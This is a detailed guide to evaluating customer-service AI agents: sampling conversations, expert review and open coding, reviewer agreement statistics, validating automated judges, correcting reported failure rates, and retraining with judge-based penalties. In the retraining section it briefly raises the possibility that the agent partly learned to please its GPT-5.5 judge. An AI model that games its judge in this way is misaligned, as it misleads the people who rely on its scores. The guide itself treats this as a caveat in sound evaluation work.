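A review describes the version of the agent that produced the conversations, and companies change their agents often. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends a new review after any significant change to the model, prompt or features, and after incidents or a surge in complaints. It suggests reading at least 100 new conversations per review, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week between reviews. A mature agent might need only a monthly review. These numbers come from the site's experience with companies, not from a study.

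The weekly reading can easily miss a new fault. If a fault affects 5% of conversations, 15 random ones have only a 54% chance of containing an example, and reaching 95% would take four weeks at that pace. hamel.dev suggests using the weekly reading for unusual conversations, such as very long ones. This may reveal some faults sooner but miss others entirely. The company should therefore read a large batch at once after a major change.

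Switching to a newer model, even a better one, is also a reason to review conversations again. Teams adapt their instructions and tests to a particular model's behavior, and Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent that had worked well. One team kept old models running alongside their replacements for this reason.

A policy change can make an unchanged agent's answers wrong. Suppose a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 on 1 June, but customers who bought earlier keep the longer period. Experts should read conversations about purchases from both May and June, because the agent may apply either rule to everyone. The company also has to recheck its older verdicts before using them as examples, because an answer that was right before the change may now be wrong.

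Showing that a change improved the agent is much harder. A company would need to read about 1,140 random conversations from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 4% to 2%. With 100 from each, a fall from four failures to two could easily be due to chance. The kinds of questions customers ask may also have changed in the meantime. T-Tech avoided that problem by running the agents it compared at the same time and drawing random conversations from each over the same period.

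## Reading a conversation, recording what is wrong and checking the reviewer

Even a well-chosen sample gives a misleading failure rate if the reviewers don't notice the failures in it. A reviewer can work through each conversation in this order:

1. Open the whole conversation beside the customer's record, the policy in force that day and what happened afterwards.
2. Decide whether the customer got the right result before studying the agent's steps.
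3. Write free notes on anything wrong or missing.
4. Mark the conversation pass or fail, and rate how serious each fault is.
5. Quote the words that caused the problem.
6. After reading a batch, group the notes into categories.

Experiments support some of these steps, and practitioners' experience supports the others.

### Start with the outcome

The reviewer needs the policy as it stood on the day of the conversation. If a shop shortened its returns period on 1 June, a reviewer who checks a May conversation against the current page will mark a correct answer wrong. She also needs to see the outcome, which may be a refund, an engineer's visit or an angry message a week later. If an agent takes many internal steps, its builders can make their own viewer that shows reviewers only the details that matter for that agent. Strick van Linschoten (2025) reports this advice in *Error analysis to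 find failure modes*, from a course taught by Husain and Shankar.

The course also advises reviewers to focus on the final result rather than the intermediate steps, and to leave the cause of a failure for later. In the broadband conversation, the trace shows four successful tool calls and a fee that matches the policy page, so a reviewer who started there could miss the fact that the company had charged a bereaved family £84.

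A reviewer who reads only the transcript can miss a bad outcome. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 American college students to use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and report conversations they thought worth reflecting on. The students described what they had wanted and how it had gone, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Two researchers then independently classified the 194 conversations with usable transcripts, reading the student's purpose and account of the outcome before the transcript.

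The average rating was 4.19, but 45 of the 194 conversations (23%) had failed. One student sent ChatGPT 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The transcript looked productive, but the student wrote that ChatGPT was "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time".

The researchers counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one, so they could not count errors the students missed. The students also chose which conversations to report, so 23% is not a failure rate for ChatGPT in general. In 11 of the 45 failures, neither the note nor the transcript showed what had gone wrong.

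A company can collect similar notes by asking customers, a week or two later, what they wanted and whether they got it. The delay allows time to see whether a refund arrives. An expert still has to judge the result, because the customer may not know what she was entitled to. The bereaved daughter, for example, might pay the £84 and report that the company closed the account as she asked.

Knowing the outcome can also make a reviewer unfair, because people tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it turned out badly. Psychologists call this outcome bias. If an agent correctly books an engineer for Tuesday and the engineer is ill that day, the customer still has no broadband, but the agent did nothing wrong.

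The reviewer should record separately whether the customer got the right result and whether the agent acted properly on what it knew or could have looked up. To check for outcome bias, the company can give a few of the same conversations to a second reviewer with the outcome hidden.

### Write notes before choosing categories

After judging the outcome, the reviewer reads from the beginning and writes down faults in her own words, a practice called open coding. A note should explain the problem to someone who hasn't read the conversation. For example, "the customer says this is her third message, and the agent greets her as if it were her first" is more useful than "bad tone", which will mean little a week later.

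Husain and Shankar suggest starting with the first failure in each conversation, because an early failure often causes later ones. They also allow reviewers to record every independent failure if they have time. Domain experts should usually record them all, since a later failure may need its own fix.

According to Strick van Linschoten's notes from the course, reading 100 traces takes an estimated hour, or about 36 seconds each. In that time a reviewer may notice an agent repeating itself, but can hardly check a refund against the policy and the customer's orders.

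A checklist given to reviewers from the start covers only the failures that somebody has already thought of, although ticks are quick to make and easy to count. A reviewer with boxes for accuracy, politeness and a completed cancellation could tick all three for the broadband conversation. Lumivate's automated judge was limited in the same way, since half of the recurring problems fit no category on its sheet. An "other" box helps a little, but people working through a list tend to look for what is on it.

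Reviewers given a detailed form may still not read closely. Oliveira and colleagues found that their evaluators reduced complicated scoring forms to simpler impressions, and sometimes rewarded an answer for being fluent, long or apparently complete. Even when the evaluators gave identical scores, they explained them differently, and a company that kept only the scores would miss those differences.

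Once the reviewer has a batch of notes, she groups similar ones and counts the notes in each group, a step called axial coding. For example, she might put the bereaved family's fee and the gym's three-month limit for a member starting chemotherapy in one category, "missed an exception for death or illness". Each category should be specific enough that a reader can tell whether a conversation belongs in it. A language model can suggest groups, but the expert should decide, because a model might separate these two cases into broadband and gyms. The reviewer then reads more conversations, splitting or merging categories until further reading no longer changes them.

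### How standards change during the reading

Reviewers can't write a complete list of categories beforehand, partly because reading changes their idea of a good answer. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). In their study, nine people with programming experience tested software that helps users write automatic checks for a language model's output. In the example task, the model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants graded some of the outputs and chose rules for checking the rest.

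Five of the nine participants wanted to add rules when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted rules they already had. Two of them first failed any output containing a word that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the words were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad.

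New rules are usually an improvement, but reinterpreting existing ones can lower the standard. A reviewer who has seen an agent omit the returns deadline 40 times may stop seeing the omission as a fault. She should change a rule because she has learned something about the policy or the customers, not because the agent keeps breaking it. When she changes one, she should record the date and reason, then recheck the conversations she judged under the old rule. Otherwise, the agent may appear to improve between March and May only because she became more lenient.

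A later experiment gives a reason to write down expert knowledge before the reading starts. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) recruited five dietitians and five mathematics teachers for *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. Each expert read three requests to a chatbot, such as one from a woman with Crohn's disease seeking dietary advice, and listed what a good answer should contain. They then read three answers to each request and revised their lists. Ten lay users and five language models did the same.

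The experts added requirements when they found errors. One dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, and added that a good answer should include neither. But the requirements from experts, lay users and models also began to overlap, and the shared ones were often for features of the answers they had just read, such as headings and bullet points.

The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 requirements about asking follow-up questions before they saw any answers, and 0.6 afterwards. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because they did not need to repeat requirements already on their list. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the answers may also have narrowed the experts' attention.

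Before reading a batch of cancellation requests, a senior operator could spend ten minutes listing what a good answer must contain when a customer is moving house, can't pay or has lost a relative. If she compares the list with her notes only after reading each conversation, it can remind her of omissions without limiting what she looks for as she reads.

### Verdicts, severity and evidence

A reviewer who marks pass or fail has to make a decision that she could avoid by giving a score of 3 out of 5. Scores also depend heavily on who gives them. In the diary-app study by Ng and colleagues, the six specialists' average scores for correctness ranged from 2.75 to 4.88 out of 5. The specialists didn't all read the same answers, but the researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in strictness. Strict and lenient reviewers will also disagree about pass and fail, but they can define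 that one boundary more easily than the four boundaries on a five-point scale.

A fail mark alone treats a clumsy greeting like an unlawful fee, so each fault also needs a severity. A company might use three levels:

- A critical fault costs the customer money, legal rights, privacy or safety.
- A serious fault causes distress or considerable extra work.
- A minor fault is an annoyance.

The company also has to decide which severity levels make the whole conversation fail. It might fail every conversation with a critical or serious fault and pass those with only minor faults.

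The reviewer quotes the words that show each fault so that a colleague can check the finding quickly. In ambiguous cases, Ojewale and colleagues similarly wrote one sentence identifying the passage or student's note on which they based their decision. An omission has no faulty words to quote, so the reviewer can quote the customer's words that should have prompted the missing information.

These requirements make recording a failure more work than recording a pass, which can bias the results. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked carbon-emission figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. When the workers had to correct any error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. Bonus payments had no consistent effect.

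A company can reduce this temptation by having reviewers mark and quote the faults first, then write corrections in a separate session. It can also ask reviewers to do a little work when they pass a conversation, such as naming the policy they checked. Experts may be more conscientious than the online workers, but they have less time.

Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. This is somewhat reassuring for a company whose operators distrust the agent, though none of the workers in the study risked losing a job to the system they were checking.

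### A record of the broadband conversation

The reviewer's record of the broadband conversation might begin, "Fail, critical. We closed the line as the daughter asked, but charged the family £84 they shouldn't have to pay. The agent treated a death as an ordinary cancellation." The reviewer then lists the faults.

| Fault | Words in the conversation | Severity | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
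| Missed the exception to the fee | "an early-termination fee of £84 applies" | Critical | Waive the fee and tell the daughter that she has nothing to pay for ending the contract early |
| Asked for a PIN that a relative may have no way of finding | "I need the account holder's four-digit PIN" | Serious | Ask for the mother's name, address and telephone number, and pass the case to the bereavement team |
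| Made a retention offer after a death | "I can offer you 30% off the monthly price" | Serious | Make no offer |
| Sent the final bill where the daughter may never see it | "will go to the email address on the account" | Serious | Ask who is dealing with the mother's affairs and where to send the bill |

The daughter found a PIN that worked, but many relatives could not have. The check also confirmed only that she had her mother's PIN, not who she was. The agent mentioned the final bill but never asked whether anyone could still open the mother's email. If nobody can, the family may first hear of the bill from a reminder or a debt collector.

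A reviewer who stopped at the first failure would record only the PIN. The engineers might then fix the identity check and leave the fee and the discount unchanged.

The record can also include the reply the agent should have given. The reviewer might write, "I'm very sorry for your loss. There is no fee for closing your mother's account. I'll pass you to our bereavement team, and they won't need her PIN." Someone also has to refund the £84, so the record should name the person who will contact the daughter.

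### How far two readers agree

Any reviewer will miss some faults. The most direct check is for a second person to read some of the same conversations without seeing the first reader's notes. Zhang and colleagues did this at Lumivate with 80 conversations. Both readers used the same written definitions, and neither saw the automated judge's scores or comments.

| | Second reader flagged a fault | Second reader found none | Total |
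|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flagged a fault | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| First reader found none | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 9 | 71 | 80 |

The readers agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%. But they would often have agreed by chance, because each passed most of the conversations. If they had flagged conversations at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 74% of them, with both flagging about 2% (15/80 × 9/80) and both passing about 72% (65/80 × 71/80).

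Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lumivate's kappa is (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742), or 0.61. Kappa is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they agree perfectly. A second reader who passed every conversation without opening it would have agreed with the first reader 81% of the time, but kappa would have been 0. Since Lumivate's readers had only 80 conversations and few faults to compare, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.83.

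A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about failures. Lumivate's two readers flagged 16 conversations between them, but both flagged only eight. In Ng and colleagues' study, when one developer decided that the diary supported a claim, the other agreed about 85% of the time, but when one decided that it did not, the other agreed only 48% of the time. A company should therefore report how often its reviewers agree on failures, as well as how often they agree overall.

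Kappa also can't show who is right, because two operators who had learned the same outdated rule could agree perfectly and both be wrong. At Lumivate, seven of the eight disagreements were about real faults that one reader had missed, so neither reader had a complete list.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many faulty conversations both readers missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Lumivate's first reader flagged 15 conversations, including eight (89%) of the nine that the second flagged. If the first reader caught 89% of all the faulty conversations, there were about 17 in total (15 × 9/8 = 16.9). The two readers flagged 16 between them, so they would have missed only about one.

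This calculation assumes that the two readings are independent, meaning that a reader is no more likely to notice a fault if the other reader also noticed it. In practice, both readers will catch most of the obvious faults and miss many of the subtle ones. Suppose ten conversations have obvious faults, which each reader catches 90% of the time, and 20 have subtle faults, which each catches 10% of the time. Each reader would flag about 11 conversations, and they would have about eight in common. The formula would give about 15 faulty conversations, half the true number of 30.

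Lumivate's real total is therefore probably higher than 17. The shared definitions may also have led both readers to look for the same things. A senior operator and an engineer know different things, so they would probably make a more independent pair than two operators.

When two reviewers disagree, they should record their original verdicts before discussing the evidence. Ojewale and colleagues' two readers settled every disagreement within two rounds by rereading the transcript and the student's note. The company should calculate agreement from the original verdicts, because verdicts revised after a successful discussion will always match. If the reviewers still disagree after reading the same words and policy, the policy is probably unclear, and someone with authority needs to settle it.

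A reviewer may also disagree with her own earlier verdict. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them it would return. The consistency of their ratings was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect. A researcher's score out of 10 had to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from ordinary inconsistency and counted as a change of mind.

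Checking a termination fee is much less subjective than judging the promise of a research idea, so operators will probably be more consistent. The company can test this by adding a few old conversations to a later batch and comparing the new reviews with the originals.

### Trying to refute the findings

A second reading mainly reveals missed faults. To remove false alarms, a company can have someone try to disprove the first reviewer's findings. Lumivate's later review included this step, though the second reader may have been a language model. The review confirmed 85 of the 147 suspected problems (58%) and refuted 22. Zhang and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 40, so the share of suspected problems that were real could be from 58% to 85%.

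This check takes less time than a full second reading because the second person looks only at the suspected problems, but it can't catch anything the first reader missed. A person who is trying to refute findings may also reject a real fault that is hard to prove, such as a breach of an unwritten exception. The company should require a reason for each rejection, such as a policy or a line in the trace. If the second person can't find a relevant rule, they should ask an expert instead of rejecting the finding.

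### Tone

Reviewers agree much less about tone than about facts. Ng and colleagues measured agreement among their specialists with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can also handle several readers and count a small difference in scores as a small disagreement. Alpha was 0.60 for correctness, 0.27 for length and 0.15 for tone.

About a quarter of the specialists' remarks criticised the tone or language, for example for being condescending, too direct or unsympathetic. Some specialists disliked exclamation marks, commands and motivational phrases. Most of the tone scores were close together, which can lower alpha, so the alpha of 0.15 may make the disagreement look worse than it was.

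A company shouldn't ignore comments about tone, but it has to separate lapses from preferences. A lapse conflicts with something in the conversation or with a rule the company has adopted. "Great, let's get your claim started!" is a lapse because the customer has just said her house burned down. A reviewer who wanted the broadband agent to end with "With sympathy" instead of "Please take care" would be expressing a preference, because nothing the daughter wrote and no company rule makes either phrase wrong.

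The reviewer can test a comment by completing the sentence "This is wrong because the customer had said..." or "This is wrong because our rules require...". If she can't complete either, she should record the comment as a preference and not count it towards a fail. T-Tech also doesn't count subjective preferences as errors.

The same feature can be a preference in one conversation and a lapse in another. An exclamation mark is a matter of taste in a parcel update but a lapse in a reply to news of a death. If several reviewers independently dislike the same phrase, the company may want to write a rule about it. It should ask some customers first, because the diary app's users liked its tone more than the specialists did.

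### The judge's score and the reviewer's fatigue

A reviewer who sees an automated judge's verdict before reading the conversation is likely to be influenced by it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label extracts from community discussions by theme, for example as showing mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each extract. In the main experiment, the majority's choices matched 40% of GPT-4's labels when readers worked without seeing them, and between 81% and 87% when other readers saw them first, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling readers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this.

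The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues found that its labels scored 0.47 out of 1 when compared with those of people who had worked alone, but the same labels scored 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. The readers also agreed with each other more. All five readers chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone, but 38% when the software had already highlighted them. A company that calculated agreement from such readings might think its reviewers had become more reliable.

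These readers were not experts, and the themes were open to interpretation. A compliance officer might resist a wrong suggestion about a rule she knows well, but the study did not test this. The suggestions did not save time either, although the readers who saw them also had an extra question to answer. The simplest precaution is to hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own.

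After the reviewer has read her first 30 conversations, Husain and Shankar let software search for failures like those she found, and she accepts or rejects each result. This finds more examples quickly, but seeing the software's suggestions can influence her judgment, an effect that Schroeder and colleagues measured. The software could instead mix the conversations it flags with others in her queue, and show why it flagged them only after she has given her verdict.

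*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that hiding the scores removes this influence, but argues that it also leaves the expert without support. Software can still help her without offering a verdict, for example by finding the relevant policy or adding up a refund.

There is less evidence about fatigue. *Improving Multi-turn Task Completion in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2025) warned participants that reading conversations for a long time can be tiring, and advised breaks. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how individuals judge chatbot replies, used only short conversations, divided them into batches of ten and shuffled the order within each batch. These precautions are sensible, but they don't prove that fatigue makes reviewers miss faults. Zhang, Wang and Chen found no clear effect of the time of day or of an idea's position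 in the session, but each session had only seven ideas.

A customer-service company has to give its reviewers long conversations as well as short ones, because some faults appear only over many messages. It can still keep review sessions short, since ten conversations at five minutes each take less than an hour. If the company shuffles the conversations and records their order, it can check whether reviewers find fewer faults towards the end of a session.

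## Turning expert comments into checks, training signals and release decisions

### Matching each finding to a remedy

The reviewer's record of the broadband conversation lists four faults, and no single change would fix them all. The fee may come from a policy page that doesn't cover deaths. The PIN request and the discount offer probably come from the agent's instructions. The agent can't send the final bill to the right person unless it has a way to record a new address. The company therefore has to find the cause of each fault before choosing a fix.

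| Cause | Example | Remedy | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written policy is wrong or incomplete | The gym's page limits every pause to three months | Correct the policy text | Content editor, after asking the staff |
| The agent can't see a record | It guesses why a parcel is late | Give it a tool that reads the courier's notes | Back-end developers |
| The instructions ask for the wrong thing | It offers a discount after a death | Change the instructions | The agent's developers |
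| A fixed fault may come back | It promises an exact arrival time | Add an automated check | Developers, with an expert to define the fault |
| The agent keeps breaking clear instructions | It confuses the inviter with the invited friend | Retrain the model or replace it | Machine-learning engineers |
| The case needs judgement or authority | A man asks where his former wife's phone went | Hand such cases to operators | Service manager |

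Handing cases to operators is also the quickest temporary fix. The broadband company could start sending every conversation that mentions a death to its bereavement team today, and correct the policy page and the instructions later. T-Tech's agent hands over a conversation when the customer asks for a person, rejects the agent's explanation or needs something the agent can't do. It doesn't hand over a question just for being difficult if its sources contain the answer.

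Missing records may be a more common cause than bad policy text. To look for gaps, Stoianov and colleagues used a language model to split 2,760 replies from T-Tech's operators to customers into 8,680 factual claims. The model then searched for each claim in the knowledge base and customer data that the agent could use. About a quarter of the claims lacked full support.

| What was missing | Claims |
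|---|---|
| A customer's record, or part of it | about 1,130 |
| A general rule or instruction | about 580 |
| Guidance on handling the case, such as whether the company can reconsider a decision | about 480 |

Better policy pages could not have closed the largest of these gaps, because the operators had seen records that the agent couldn't open.

The model's list still needed human review. In a test on 100 examples, it found 90% of the real gaps, but about a third of the gaps it reported were false. For some of these, the rule was already in the knowledge base, and for others the operator may have been wrong. A content editor read five examples from each group of similar gaps, searched the company's documents and asked the responsible team only if the search failed. One missing rule was that a customer's status updates within 96 hours of meeting a promotion's requirements. The editing took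 an estimated five days and the new tools about a week.

Failures caused by an agent's instructions are easier to fix if the company can tell which instruction is at fault. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank keeps its agents' general instructions, procedures, reply templates and tool descriptions as separate parts, each with its own version number. If an agent fails to verify an address, the developers find the step responsible and change only that.

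Gupta and colleagues say that such a fix doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. That seems risky, because the model reads all parts of the prompt together. When Nubank moved one agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customer data unless explicitly instructed to. The developers fixed this by adding one instruction. GPT-5 did better on most of Nubank's checks, but its answers were wordier. The developers would have missed the wordiness if they had rerun only the check on data lookups.

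### From 674 answers to ten checks

T-Tech's assessors gave free-form comments on 674 answers that the agent had written for real conversations the old bot had failed to close. The researchers grouped the comments by type of error, partly with a language model and partly by hand. They set aside preferences about greetings and phrasing, then wrote 14 yes-or-no checks for the errors that recurred.

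Next they ran the checks on the agent's answers and on operators' replies to the same conversations. They kept a check only if the agent failed it in more than 5% of dialogues and significantly more often than the operators did. A difference counted as significant only if the 95% confidence interval for the agent's failure rate lay entirely above the operators' interval.

Ten checks remained. Three cover mandatory rules, required record lookups and privacy. Four cover how the agent explains a bonus and what the customer should do next. The last three cover misleading extra detail and how the agent delivers bad news.

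Comparing the agent with operators stops a company from training it to meet a standard that nobody meets. But the rule also discards some useful checks. If the agent disclosed another customer's details in 1% of conversations, a check for this would fall below the 5% limit. The comparison would also rule out a check if operators had the same bad habit. A company should therefore keep a check for every critical error, however rare.

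An expert's comment concerns one conversation, but a useful test needs many like it, and software can write the variations. *PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that rewrites shoppers' questions, keeping them realistic, until an agent answers badly. In one example, the shopper asks how many audio inputs a television has and whether she can use a 3.5 mm cable. The agent answers, "The product has 2 audio inputs," and ignores her question about the cable.

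A small test agent gave unhelpful answers to about 56% of the program's questions and 46% of those from the best earlier method. But a language model decided which answers were unhelpful, and Lu and colleagues compared its scores with three experts' labels on only 30 samples. An expert should confirm that each new answer is unhelpful before the company adds the question to its tests.

### Testing a check against expert labels

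To know how far to trust a check, a company needs both its recall and its specificity (the share of acceptable conversations it passes). To measure them, experts label a set of conversations that the developers did not use when writing the check, and the company compares those labels with the check's results.

An automated check can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. At Nubank, three operations analysts who knew the business labelled examples for each automated judge, and a majority vote decided each label. The analysts also explained their verdicts in writing, and software used these explanations to rewrite the judge's instructions. Gupta and colleagues report the accuracy before and after the rewrite.

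| What the judge checks | Always giving the commoner answer | First instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Verification of the customer's input | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Use of the delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 51% | 74% | 77% |

With the developers' first instructions, the judge that checks whether the agent verified customers' input was less accurate than one that always gave the same answer. The rewritten instructions look much better, but the analysts had labelled only 90 examples for this judge, and the final test used about 27 of them. On those, the rewritten judge got about three more right than a judge that always gave the more common answer. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the remaining mistakes were missed faults or false alarms.

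Nubank also compared different models as judges. After the rewriting, some pairs of models agreed on the card-reissue check with a kappa of 0.95, but the judge that Nubank tested against its analysts was still wrong about 18% of the time.

T-Tech's tests show what a company can learn by looking at individual disagreements. Its main judge flags an answer as a hallucination if it makes a claim unsupported by the agent's evidence, distorts or contradicts that evidence, or breaks a response rule. The researchers compared the judge with assessors' labels on 1,025 answers not used to develop it. They counted an answer as faulty if at least one assessor had flagged it. The judge caught 74% of the faulty answers, and the published figures imply that it passed only about 66% of the good ones.

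The researchers then went through all 291 disagreements.

| What they found | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge missed a real error | 103 |
| The assessors had flagged currency symbols that their own screen had garbled | 70 |
| The judge objected to an unsupported but harmless addition | 67 |
| The judge found a required detail missing, and the assessors hadn't noticed | 40 |
| Other | 11 |

In 110 cases, then, the expert labels were wrong. Correcting them raises the judge's recall to about 83% and its specificity to about 81%. These figures are probably still too favourable, because the researchers didn't recheck the answers that both the judge and the assessors had passed, and any error that both missed still counts as a correct verdict. A company should have an expert reread a random sample of those answers too.

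A judge also tends to perform better on the examples its developers worked with. T-Tech has a second judge that checks whether the agent addressed the customer's need, for instance by noticing that the customer was upset or had asked for a person. The developers revised its instructions using 276 labelled answers, on which 19% of its flags were wrong. On 270 new answers from other versions of the agent, 35% of its flags were wrong. The revision still raised recall on the new answers from 42% to 75%.

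### Correcting the reported rate

Once a company knows a check's recall and specificity, it can estimate how many failures lie behind the rate that the check reports. The reported rate is a mixture of real failures that the check caught and good conversations that it flagged by mistake:

reported = true × recall + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (reported + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

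Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to automated judges. Suppose a judge flags 10% of conversations as failures, with recall of 0.20 and specificity of 0.95. The estimated true failure rate is 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%. In 1,000 conversations, about 333 would be failures, and the judge would flag 67 of them. It would also flag 33 of the 667 good conversations, for a total of 100.

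The estimate depends heavily on specificity when recall is this low.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate when 10% is reported and recall is 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 47% |
| 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0% |

If specificity were 0.90, false alarms alone would produce a reported rate of 10%, so the flags would not be evidence of any failures. Zhang and colleagues assumed Lumivate's specificity instead of measuring it, and they based recall on the share of recurring problems caught, not the share of faulty conversations. Their figures therefore illustrate the size of the problem but don't estimate Lumivate's real failure rate. They suggest that experts label about 200 examples to get usable values.

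The formula gives no usable estimate when a check reports no failures. With the same recall and specificity, a reported rate of zero gives an estimated true rate of minus 33%. With perfect specificity, the estimate is zero however many failures the check misses. Lumivate's release gate reported zero while missing failures because it ignored the judge's misfiled notes.

A company should measure its judge's accuracy again after a large change to the agent, because the old measurements may no longer apply. T-Tech's judge flagged 8.6% of the final agent's answers on the company's offline test. With the corrected recall of 83% and specificity of 81%, the formula gives an impossible fault rate of about minus 16%. A judge that wrongly flags 19% of good answers would flag more than 8.6% of all answers when most of them are good. The judge's specificity must therefore have been higher for the final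 agent than for the 1,025 labelled answers, about two thirds of which were faulty. The labelled answers probably included more borderline cases.

The labelled set also needs enough failures. If experts label 200 random conversations and find ten failures, a judge that catches six has a measured recall of 60%, but its real recall could plausibly be from 31% to 83%. The company can add more failures without distorting the result, because it calculates recall from the failures alone. But it shouldn't add failures that the judge found, because they would inflate its measured recall.

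### Whether automated scores for tone are fair

Checks on tone need further testing, because a judge may react to wording unrelated to the quality of the service. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 language models that score human operators. They made copies of 3,000 real call-centre transcripts that differed in one respect, such as the operator's name, how often she said "please" or how strongly she expressed sympathy. The models then answered the same yes-or-no questions about each copy, such as whether the operator had acknowledged the customer's concern.

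Depending on the model, the verdict changed in 5.4% to 13.0% of the pairs. In one pair, the conversations differed only in whether the name was a woman's or a man's, and the model gave opposite verdicts. Telling the model about the operator's past scores had the strongest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts. Larger models were generally more consistent, but more accurate models weren't necessarily fairer. Instructions to be fair helped only a little.

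Some of these changes in verdict may be justified. If a customer has just said that her mother died, "I see" is a worse reply than "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that", and a judge that marks it down may be right. According to the study, the two replies differ only in strength, so a yes-or-no verdict should be the same for both. The tests with changed names are better evidence of unfairness, because the name is irrelevant however the conversation is read.

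The study doesn't cover AI agents, but the problem affects them when a company uses one judge to compare an agent with its operators, as T-Tech did to choose its ten checks. An agent can apologise fluently in every reply, while an operator with six chats open may write "Sorry about that, checking now". If the judge gives higher scores to fluent apologies, the agent will look better even when the operator solved the customer's problem sooner.

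A company can run the same kind of test on its own judge by changing only the name, politeness or past scores in conversations that experts have already labelled. It should also have the judge score some unchanged conversations twice, since its verdict may vary between runs. Narrow questions probably help too, because "Did the agent acknowledge that the customer's house had burned down?" leaves less room for stylistic preference than "Was the agent empathetic?"

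### Retraining the agent

Some faults persist after the company has corrected the policy text, the tools and the instructions. T-Tech used software to rewrite the instructions for Qwen3.6-27B, the model it later trained, and test 50 versions. The best version reduced the share of flagged answers from 68.6% to 58.6%, still far too high for customers.

The company then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each of 4,270 past conversations, automated judges scored them, and training made responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most of the score depended on whether the evidence the agent had retrieved supported its claims, and whether it had given the customer the same verifiable information as a human operator had.

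The ten checks entered the score as a penalty. Each check had a weight from 0.1 to 0.5, with the highest weights for mandatory rules and restricted information. For each answer, the software added up the weights of the checks it had broken, plus a smaller amount if it had missed the customer's need. This gave a severity v, with a maximum of 1. It then calculated:

final score = score for content × (1 − 0.6v)

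An answer with no other faults would keep 70% of its score if it broke one mandatory rule and 40% if it broke two.

Stoianov and colleagues compared this penalty with an earlier one based on the agent's general rulebook, keeping the rest of the scoring the same. They tested both versions on 500 conversations not used in training.

| Result | Rulebook penalty | Penalty from the assessors' comments |
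|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged as hallucinations | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Responses that addressed the customer's need | 60.5% | 70.5% |
| Conversations in which the agent gave an answer | 78.2% | 89.3% |

The agent didn't achieve this by refusing hard questions, since it answered more of them than before. But the comparison tests the new penalty as a whole, including the part for missing the customer's need, so it doesn't show which checks helped or whether some did nothing. GPT-5.5 judged the answers both in training and in the test, so the agent may have partly learned to give answers that GPT-5.5 scores highly.

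The researchers partly addressed this concern by having three other models judge the final agent. With all three, as with GPT-5.5, the agent had a lower hallucination rate than an earlier version trained to imitate GPT-5.5's work. But the rate varied widely by judge, from 1.5% with Kimi K3 to 9.5% with GPT-5.2. A company can therefore use such a rate to compare two versions under the same judge, but not to tell its board that 8.6% of answers are wrong.

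T-Tech also tried training the agent to answer in the style of its operators. This version won 74% of the decided comparisons with the final agent when judged against templates of good operator answers. But it closed only 78.6% of real customers' conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent. The two versions also differed in other parts of their scoring, so style may not be the whole reason. The result still supports the decision to set aside the assessors' preferences about phrasing.

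Airbnb gets its training data from operators while they work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the AI suggests two answers to an operator instead of replying to the customer. The operator chooses the better answer and says whether she used it and why. She also marks which of the documents behind it were relevant and adds anything that was missing. Forty operators did this for more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each, and handled as many customers as colleagues who weren't labelling.

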